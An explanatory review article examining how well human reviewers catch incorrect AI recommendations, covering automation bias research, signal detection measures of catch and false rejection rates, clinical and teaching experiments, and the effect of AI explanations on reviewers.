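# Can Human Reviewers Detect Incorrect AI Recommendations? Explanations, Confidence, Override Powers and the Checking of Evidence

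## The reviewer's task and how error detection is measured

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision and a person, the reviewer, accepts or overrides it. Radiologists do this when they read scans that an AI has already marked, as do bank clerks when they check transactions that software has flagged as suspicious. The reviewer is there because the system makes mistakes, so review protects people only to the extent that the reviewer notices them. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether reviewers notice such mistakes, starting with pilots and cockpit computers.

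Suppose a household makes an insurance claim for a kitchen floor ruined by water. An AI system reads the claim form, the policy, the photographs and a plumber's report, then recommends that the claims assessor refuse the claim because the policy excludes slow leaks. The assessor can accept or override the recommendation. Refusal is right if the pipe had been dripping for months and wrong if it burst. The plumber's report settles which happened, so it is the decision-critical evidence.

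An insurer who has to show that a human oversees the system will usually point to the explanation beside the recommendation, an experienced assessor who is confident of spotting a bad one, and the override button. An assessor can have all of these without verifying the recommendation, which would mean opening the plumber's report to find out whether the pipe burst. The explanation, such as highlighted phrases or a paragraph of reasons, shows why the system recommends refusal, but it may be faithful to the system's reasoning even if the system misread the report. The assessor can feel confident without opening the file. The override button lets the assessor act on a doubt but doesn't provide grounds for having one.

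Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three forms, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over from a system that has failed or reached its limits. In error detection, a person spots an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either alone. The claims assessor's job is error detection. According to Gaube and colleagues, success at it depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. They also warn that badly designed oversight can leave a person responsible for preventing harm with no real means of doing so.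 This matters even more where the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as the European Union's AI Act does.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

After airliners acquired computers that diagnosed faults and recommended responses, researchers soon saw crews following bad advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment published in 1992 by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so despite contrary evidence from other cockpit instruments, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

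The usual definition of automation bias comes from *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. It covers errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong automated directive, either without checking it or despite contrary signs, as when the assessor refuses the burst-pipe claim because the screen recommends refusal. An error of omission is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert, as when the assessor pays on a forged invoice because no fraud warning appeared.

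Pilots' beliefs about good practice did not stop them from acting on a false alert. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alerting display showed a false engine-fire alert. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, then stated in a questionnaire that such an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

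*Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment by her group at the University of Illinois in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The gauges, on the same screen, were always correct, and the experimenters told these students so and warned them that the aid could err. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same six among students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

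The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of the events when it announced 94%. An inflated opinion of it therefore does not explain why they followed its wrong directives. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had taken on responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of those directives (a correlation of 0.66).

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" on every directive, and telling students that they *must* verify directives did not change the number of wrong directives they followed. Only teaching students about the two kinds of error helped, and the effect was modest. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Errors of omission did not fall.

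Skitka's students were also operating a joystick with one hand, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not they had responded. An assessor who has a morning to read a file is better placed to notice errors. But divided attention cannot be the whole cause, since Jovchevski and colleagues note that a later review also found automation bias in single tasks, such as reading electrocardiograms. They call the bias weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence within reach, and strong when the person knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. An insurer that puts the plumber's report next to the recommendation may correct weak bias, but this does little for an assessor who has read the report and still defers. A count of button presses is not enough to determine which kind of bias Skitka's students had.

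### Catch rate and false rejection rate

In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. By this measure the aid was a success, but the total concealed a new kind of failure, because the aid was right on the large majority of events.

Overall accuracy can rank an assessor who catches errors below one who accepts every recommendation. Suppose an insurer's AI makes 1,000 recommendations to either pay or refuse a claim, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. An assessor who accepts them all without opening a file is right 90% of the time. A second assessor looks for errors and overrides 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but also 45 of the 900 right ones. Since there are only two choices, each override either corrects an error or introduces one. She therefore makes 40 plus 855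 correct decisions, an accuracy of 89.5%.

So a study of reviewers needs two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects. It is 40% for the assessor who looks and zero for the one who does not. The false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. By this measure, Skitka's aided students had a catch rate of about 35% on wrong directives. Their errors of omission have to be counted separately, because in those cases there was no recommendation to reject.

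Neither rate means much without the other. For example, a reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting every recommendation. One reviewer can both over-rely on the AI, by accepting wrong recommendations, and under-rely on it, by rejecting correct ones.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory connects the two rates. Psychologists use it to study how people pick out a signal from noise, and here the signal is a wrong recommendation. Each recommendation raises some doubt in the reviewer. Wrong ones raise more doubt on average, but the amount varies, so a plausible error may raise less doubt than a correct recommendation in an odd case. When plotted, the amounts of doubt form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones. The reviewer rejects any recommendation that raises more than a certain amount of doubt.

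Two quantities describe such a reviewer. Discrimination, written d′ (d-prime), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, which the theory calls the criterion and writes c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the observed rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

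The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64. For the assessor who looks, d′ is −0.25 + 1.64, or 1.39, and c is half of 1.90, or 0.95. The positive c means she leans towards accepting and rejects only when she has considerable doubt.

If she becomes more suspicious but no better at telling incorrect recommendations from correct ones, her d′ stays at 1.39 while her threshold falls to 0. She then catches 76 errors, nearly twice as many as before, but also rejects 219 correct recommendations.

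| Reviewer | Errors stopped (of 100) | Good recommendations rejected (of 900) | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | undefined | undefined |
| Looks for errors | 40 | 45 | 89.5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Same ability, more suspicious | 76 | 219 | 75.7% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Rejects 5% at random | 5 | 45 | 86.0% | 0 | 1.64 |

A warning to "be careful", or a frightening story about a past mistake, could produce the change from the second row to the third. The catch rate would rise sharply, and researchers who reported only that rate would conclude that the warning had made people better at finding errors. To show that reviewers have become better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, researchers have to show that d′ rose.

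The best threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false rejection. For an assessor with a d′ of 1.39, when one recommendation in ten is wrong, it is about 1.58 if the two mistakes are equally bad. She then catches 19 of every 100 errors, rejects 10 of every 900 good recommendations and reaches 90.9% accuracy, the highest she can achieve. An employer who rewards overall accuracy therefore gives her an incentive to let about four errors in five through. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the best threshold is exactly 0, which is the one the suspicious assessor uses.

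Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human oversight of unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. A catch rate is harder to compute for unfair refusals because someone must first choose a standard of fairness by which to label them, whereas a plumber's report can settle whether a pipe burst. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that use signal detection theory to study how well people validate information that an AI has extracted.

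The formulas assume bell curves of equal width, and they don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. This is why the first row of the table has no d′. Small samples are a bigger problem in practice. An experiment may show each participant only ten wrong recommendations, and someone whose true catch rate is 40% will then score anywhere from 20% to 60% nine times in ten.

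### When is it right to rely on the AI?

Catch rates and false rejection rates measure a reviewer's performance by how the cases turned out. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, computer scientists at the University of Washington, call this standard outcome-graded reliance (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). Under it, accepting a recommendation is appropriate if the recommendation was correct, and rejecting it is appropriate if it was not. Fok and Weld think this is a poor way to judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept a recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than the person would, and reject it otherwise.

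They object to grading by outcome because the grade can't be assigned until the result is known, and because identical conduct can receive opposite grades. For example, an AI might predict repayment for two loan applications that are alike in every recorded detail. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, a loan officer who accepted both predictions is judged to have relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, though nothing distinguished the cases at the time. Their strongest example is a person who has been right 60% of the time, working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, deferring to the AI is clearly sensible. Yet if the AI is wrong on that occasion, deferring is "inappropriate" when graded by outcome, though still "appropriate" when graded by strategy.

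In 100,000 cases, this AI errs once. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, and the person overrides the AI whenever they disagree. The person will overturn about 40,000 correct recommendations and have a 60% chance of stopping the one that is wrong.

Fok and Weld are right about the single case, but the objection loses much of its force over many. Luck evens out across a thousand recommendations, and where the outcome really is a matter of chance, as with the two borrowers, that puts a ceiling on the catch rate without making it meaningless. In the water claim there is little chance involved anyway, since the answer is in the file. Strategy-graded reliance has a blind spot of its own. An assessor who knows only that the AI has the better record should, by that standard, accept everything, and her catch rate will be zero. Fok and Weld acknowledge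 as much: a policy that rests on past performance alone can never make the pair better than its better member. The person has to know something about the case in hand, like the photographer who trusts automatic exposure except in snow. (An explanation, they argue, seldom helps here unless the person can use it to verify the answer.)

Fok and Weld would rather see researchers measure complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Good reliance does not guarantee a good result. In their hypothetical example, Avery and Blake sort images into a thousand classes and are 80% and 50% accurate on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. Each accepts its correct answers and classifies the remaining images unaided. Avery reaches 82% accuracy with the AI, and Blake reaches 55%. Both review the AI's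 answers perfectly, but their results differ by 27 points because a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

### The pair against its better member

Early automation researchers worried about people trusting machines too much. As the machines improved, the harm from trusting them too little grew. Radiologists, baggage screeners and people matching faces all tend to do better with a good AI than without one, but worse than the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* calls this *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it. The article suggests this happens because people want to contribute, underestimate the system even after seeing its accuracy figures, and judge a machine's advice more harshly than a colleague's.

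Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after input from the AI, as the assessor does. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation. Human and AI together performed better than the human alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone by 0.23.

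The average covers two different situations. When the human was better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments found both patterns with the same set-up and an equally accurate AI. People alone classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, reviewers are least able to catch errors in tasks where the AI outperforms them.

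Most of those systems predate the spread of generative AI, so the figures are partly out of date. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that covers only experiments with generative AI and that AI agents keep up to date. The October 2026 release of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier pool. As in the earlier analysis, human and AI together outperformed the human alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. Only 171 results could be used in the second comparison, because the other experiments didn't measure the AI by itself.

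The two meta-analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither an explanation nor a confidence score made a significant difference to how well the human-AI pair performed. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. The researchers call that comparison exploratory, and the improvement does not necessarily mean that people caught more errors. When the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that leads people to accept more of its recommendations will raise their scores above what they would achieve alone, even if they also accept its errors. Both meta-analyses pool task scores, and neither reports a catch rate.

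### When the AI and the reviewer look at the same thing

In a mathematical model from November 2026, a second opinion can make a decision worse when it relies on the same evidence as the first. For example, the assessor may see old-looking stains in the photographs, and the AI may recommend refusal based on the same stains. If she treats the recommendation as independent confirmation, she counts the stains twice.

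Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat a yes-or-no decision as a matter of cues, small pieces of evidence that a person or an AI may or may not have. Each party's cues add up to a capability, τ, and the accuracy of a party working alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve (the inverse of z). The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already holds. The person adds the AI's evidence to her own after multiplying it by a trust factor, β, which is 1 for full trust. Someone who ignores the overlap altogether, a habit that economists call correlation neglect, then reaches an accuracy of Φ(r), with

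r = (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2 × [τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A])

where H stands for the human and A for the AI. The last term under the root is the penalty for double counting.

If an assessor who is right 80% of the time alone fully trusts an AI that is right 70% of the time, the two together would be right 84% of the time when they share no cues. If the assessor already has 90% of the AI's cues, they would be right 79% of the time, so she would do better without the AI. The loss is small in this example, but it occurs even though the assessor is honest and the AI is fairly good. An assessor who correctly allowed for the overlap could not do worse by considering the AI's advice, though at 90% overlap she would gain almost nothing.

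Kong and colleagues divide the possible values of capability and overlap into three regions: complementarity, where the pair does best; impairment, where the unaided human does best; and automation, where the AI alone does best. When λ, the share of the AI's cues that the person also has, exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the person's trust in the AI, a more capable AI can even make a person who neglects the overlap less accurate, because there is more evidence to count twice. Distrust can help by raising this threshold, from half of the AI's cues at full trust to about 86% at a trust of 0.285, but it also makes the AI alone overtake the pair sooner.

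The 0.285 estimate comes from ChatBench, a data set in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone was still more accurate than people working with it, which puts it in the region of automation, while Llama was on the border of complementarity. In a simulation, setting trust to its best level recovered about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The data had too little overlap to estimate well how far people allowed for shared evidence. Both systems are far weaker than those of late 2026, and a stronger AI with the same users would be deeper in the region of automation.

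Kong and colleagues recommend training AI systems to supply what the person lacks, since that can make the pair more accurate even if the AI itself gets no better. Their model assumes that a bare answer, a probability and a written explanation all give the person the same information, which she weighs against what she already knows before deciding. The model has no step in which she goes back to the file, so it leaves out any new cue she could get from the plumber's report if she had not yet read it.

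## How often professionals catch wrong recommendations

Researchers can calculate a catch rate only if they know which recommendations are wrong, so most plant the errors themselves. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for classifying breast images and deciding the next step. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

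Eleven beginners with about five months' experience of mammography chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for 11 readers with about 13 months' experience, and 82.3% and 45.5% for five readers with nearly 11 years' experience.

The study can't show how much of the drop from 80% to 20% the wrong suggestions caused, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without the AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. The two figures come from different mammograms. Correct suggestions may have raised the first, and the 12 mammograms behind the second may have been harder. If the beginners would have rated half of those 12 correctly by themselves, the wrong suggestions lowered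 their accuracy by 30 points; if only a quarter, by about five. The veterans' advantage might also reflect only greater skill with difficult images.

The experiment compares each radiologist's readings with their own readings of different cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, is therefore too generous in crediting this design with strong internal validity. Sánchez is right, though, that the result shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but not how much it would affect routine screening, where systems err far less often than 12 times in 40.

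The true catch rate was at least 19.8%, because a radiologist could reject the wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong category. A similar experiment in Milan measured how often radiologists followed wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane's group at the European Institute of Oncology altered 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category and showed the recommendations to six breast radiologists. When the radiologists saw the advice before making their own reading, they followed 65 of 180 altered recommendations, or 36%. The share of wrong recommendations was the same as in Dratsch's Cologne experiment, but the Milan radiologists resisted most of them.

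### The same cases without the AI

Three experiments come closer to measuring the harm, because they recorded what the same people decided about the same cases without help.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers used real mistakes by the tool, choosing 14 cancers it had missed and 14 cases without cancer in which it had flagged something.

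Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each looked at three examinations of an arm or hand, said whether anything was wrong, and answered again after seeing the AI's output. The AI had done well in the laboratory but misjudged 9 of the 21 examinations used in the study.

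For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years in the field. The dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a sliding scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and deliberately made its ratings wrong for five of the lesions.

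| Reviewers and cases | Cases with wrong advice | Right without AI | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues: cancers the AI missed | 14 of 60 | 71% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues: false alarms | 14 of 60 | 21% | 39% |
| Rainey and colleagues: students | 9 of 21 | 59% | 49% |
| Rainey and colleagues: qualified radiographers | 9 of 21 | 69% | 64% |
| Küper and colleagues: dermatologists | 5 of 24 | 51% | 44% |

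These were all yes-or-no questions, so the last column is in effect the catch rate. (Küper and colleagues counted a slider left near the middle as a wrong answer, so some of the errors in that study reflect indecision.) The rate runs from 39% to 64%, but the reviewers would have made many of the same errors without the AI. Wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by seven percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by four. The declines among radiographers are uncertain because they rest on 92 decisions, many participants looked at the X-rays on their phones, and the first answers concerned single images while the final ones concerned whole examinations.

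The screening readers did 32 points worse with the AI on the cancers it missed, by far the largest drop in the table, but 18 points better on its false alarms. They called back fewer women in both groups, which is a mistake when the woman has cancer and correct when she doesn't. A single change could explain both results: an AI that marks suspicious regions may raise readers' threshold for recalling anyone, without changing how well they distinguish cancer from no cancer. Taib and colleagues favour a more specific explanation, that readers search less where the tool has marked nothing. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them because it had only ten readers, who all did the unaided round first.

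Misleading AI predictions reduced performance even more in an experiment with nursing students and nurses. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Some cases came with no AI assistance, while others came with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, notes on the patient's vital signs, or both. Participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than they did unaided, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

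A loss of about 100% presumably means that the participants no longer told the two groups of patients apart. The figure applies to the most misleading predictions, not to the average wrong one, and nearly all the participants were students. But the nurses' case differs from the dermatologists' because the participants, when unaided, easily handled the cases that the algorithm got wrong. They had the knowledge to catch these errors, but seeing the misleading predictions kept them from using it.

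The same problem arises with language models, which physicians can ask about anything in a case. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. Half of the physicians received its unmodified suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with clinically significant errors inserted in three of the six cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, though the review does not say by how much. The errors therefore affected physicians despite their training, but the trial cannot show whether the course helped because it included no untrained physicians.

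### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper and colleagues present their results as evidence that participants were cautious. Participants relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, and seldom changed an answer in response to either. A table of all 5,352 decisions can be used to check how well this caution protected them from incorrect advice.

The dermatologists received wrong advice 1,115 times. In 569 of these cases their first answer was right, and they kept it in 487 (86%). In total, 625 of the AI's errors went uncorrected, and in 543 of those the dermatologist had already been wrong or undecided before seeing the advice. Automation bias can account for at most the other 82. When a reviewer and an AI independently make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to alert the reviewer, so scepticism towards the AI would have helped only if it led the dermatologist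 to look at the lesion in a new way.

Reliance on correct advice was only very slightly stronger than reliance on incorrect advice. Küper and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance between a person's first rating and the AI's that the person then moves. It averaged about 0.1 for both, and the difference, though statistically significant, was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Wrong advice led the dermatologists to abandon 14% of their right answers, but right advice led them to correct only 10% of their wrong ones (139 of 1,384).

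They also ended up disagreeing with, or undecided about, 1,251 of the 4,237 correct recommendations, a false rejection rate of 30%. Together with a catch rate of 44%, this gives a d′ of about 0.39, far below the 1.39 of the assessor who looked for errors in the insurance example. Comparing the AI's recommendations with the answers they gave before seeing them would have given a d′ of about 0.47, so the advice did not improve their ability to tell when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but accepting every recommendation would have raised it to 79%.

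Physicians may also hold on to their own diagnoses when the advice comes from a language model. Sánchez summarises a trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions, but they did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a better model would widen the gap between the model alone and physicians using it, unless physicians also became more willing to accept its suggestions.

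So the evidence of low reliance does not contradict the evidence that wrong advice does harm. The dermatologists rejected much of both the correct and the wrong advice, and could barely tell them apart.

### Failing to notice an error, and deferring to it

An assessor may accept a wrong recommendation because they never realise that the pipe burst, or because they know it and still defer to the AI. Both cases lower the catch rate in the same way, but some experiments let researchers tell them apart.

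The eye-tracking study comes closest to observing readers fail to notice an error. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with its help and 0.47 without, a small but statistically significant reduction. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct AI suggestions did not alter their gaze. Morey and colleagues reach a similar view of the nurses from further analyses, which suggested that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right. They therefore doubt that the nurses were lazy or had consciously handed the decision over, and think that the prediction changed how the nurses assessed the patient in the first place.

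In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the error very easy to notice. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, along with a list showing whether the answer to each of its five parts was right or wrong. In the harsh version four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8, and in the generous version only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. Some teachers believed that a colleague had proposed the 5, others that an AI had. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off in either version.

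In the harsh version, the average distance was 1.39 points when the mark came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from an AI. Adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, which is the reported 22%. In the generous version, the distances were 1.94 and 1.82, and the difference was not significant. The estimate of that difference is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a joint analysis found that the label mattered more in the harsh version.

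The AI label had a smaller effect than the teachers' general tendency to leave errors partly uncorrected. Even when they thought a colleague had proposed the mark, teachers left nearly half of a harsh error in place, with the answer in front of them. They corrected generous errors less than harsh ones, whoever had proposed the mark. Goulas and colleagues write that doubts about the AI led teachers to "fully close the gap" on its generous marks, but the averages show that about 60% of the gap remained. Some of the remaining error may reflect the teachers' own ideas about marking. Several told the researchers that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account, and no group marked the exercise without a proposed mark for comparison. The experiment isolates the extra deference that an AI label produces, but it gives no false rejection rate because every proposed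 mark was wrong.

Why the label mattered is less clear. The researchers attribute most of its effect on harsh marks to a belief that the AI was competent. But this is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, and they collected those ratings only after the teachers had given their marks. An AI label also does not always add to the harm. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so much of what is called automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice.

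Trainees also sometimes defer to the AI when they have just given the right answer themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which radiology residents classified breast images and separately chose how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the resident had identified the right category, 19.4% of the management decisions changed to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this strong automation bias.

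In Milan, the radiologists also saw some of the advice only after recording their own reading. In 61 of 180 such cases, or 34%, they switched from a correct reading to the AI's wrong one. They may have done so without knowing that the AI was wrong, since a radiologist who is unsure between two neighbouring categories may treat the AI's opinion as evidence, as she would a colleague's. That can be reasonable by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard. Similarly, the dermatologists changed their answers less when they had been confident at the start. Uncertainty can justify following the AI unless the reviewer has established the answer, as the teachers could by counting ticks.

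### Why the results vary

The variation comes partly from how well reviewers can do the task themselves. A dermatologist who has only a photograph, and judges it correctly half the time, has little basis for disagreeing with the AI, because she can catch its error only by solving the case herself. The teachers could read the answer off a list, but they still did not fully act on it. The nurses were in between. They could work out the answer from the patient's vital signs, and usually did when they were not shown a prediction.

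The direction of the error also matters, though its effect varies between settings. A reader can inspect and dismiss a false alarm because the AI marks its location, but nothing directs her to a cancer that the AI missed. Skitka's students similarly missed events that their aid failed to announce. The results for the British screening readers fit this explanation, and Taib and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers.

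Beginners, however, are easily swayed by false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI raised some false alarms, including some over harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable when they read alone, but only 23% with the AI. The figures were 60% and 47% for moderately experienced readers, and 63% both times for very experienced readers. Dratsch and colleagues also found that beginners followed suggestions that were too high more than experienced readers did. Beginners have some reason to do this, since an unnecessary follow-up usually does less harm than a missed aneurysm or tumour. In signal detection terms, they set a different threshold for rejecting an alarm than for rejecting an all-clear.

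Experience does not necessarily make people good at catching errors. In the brain-scan study, the very experienced readers did no better alone than the beginners, but false alarms did not change their ratings. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more years in practice followed less of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, and were no more accurate as a result. Accuracy rose by about one point among those with more than five years' experience, and by slightly less among the rest. This pattern would be expected if experience raised the threshold for accepting advice without improving the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

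The radiographers' results hint that training may help people tell correct AI advice from wrong advice. Correct advice helped both groups about equally, raising accuracy by 13 points for students and 15 for qualified staff, but wrong advice lowered it by 10 points for students and only 4 for qualified staff. However, the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The main difference was that students changed their minds more often, after 33% of the AI's verdicts compared with 19% for qualified staff.

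Neither familiarity with technology nor long experience reliably protects professionals from wrong AI recommendations. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had its clearest effect on those who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or rated their technological skills highly, although some differences between these subgroups are uncertain. Years of teaching made no significant difference. The screening readers who missed many of the cancers that their AI had missed were specialists, and half had worked in the job for 14 years or more.

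## What explanations do to the reviewer's judgement

Most of the professionals in these experiments saw a verdict, a score or a mark on an image, with little or no reasoning. An obvious remedy is to have the AI give its reasons, so that the claims assessor can judge why it recommends refusing the water claim and override the recommendation when the reasons are bad. This works only if wrong recommendations tend to come with reasons that look wrong to her.

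### From the explanation to the conclusion

Some explanations assign a weight to each input. SHAP, a widely used method, takes the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. An input's weight is the average change in the output when that input is added, calculated over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

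Suppose the insurer's model gives refusal a probability of 30% on average. It would give 50% with only the stains in the photographs as input, 70% with only an entry reading "gradual leak" from the plumber's report, and 86% with both. The stains add 20 points if they come first and 16 if they come second, so their weight is the average, 18. The plumber's entry adds 40 points if it comes first and 36 if it comes second, so its weight is 38. The average prediction and the two weights add up to the model's 86% (30 + 18 + 38).

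The assessor sees a long bar for the plumber's report and a shorter one for the stains. The bars show only that the model's output depended heavily on an entry reading "gradual leak". They would look the same if the software had misread the report when it filled in that entry, yet she may well conclude from them that the plumber found a gradual leak and that refusal is sound.

Highlighting marks the words or image regions that most influenced the model's output. A heat map over a chest X-ray shows a doctor where the influential region is, but not what the model detected there. The doctor has to infer what it detected, and the diagnosis on the screen suggests an answer.

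A written rationale leaves the reader much less to infer. The assessor might read that the staining and the plumber's findings indicate months of seepage, which the policy excludes. This looks like a summary of the file, but a language model can write an equally fluent paragraph in favour of paying the claim.

### Highlights and heat maps

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and to answer questions from law school admission tests. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each side could correct some of the other's errors. AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, explanations raised the level of doubt people needed before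 rejecting an answer, but did not improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

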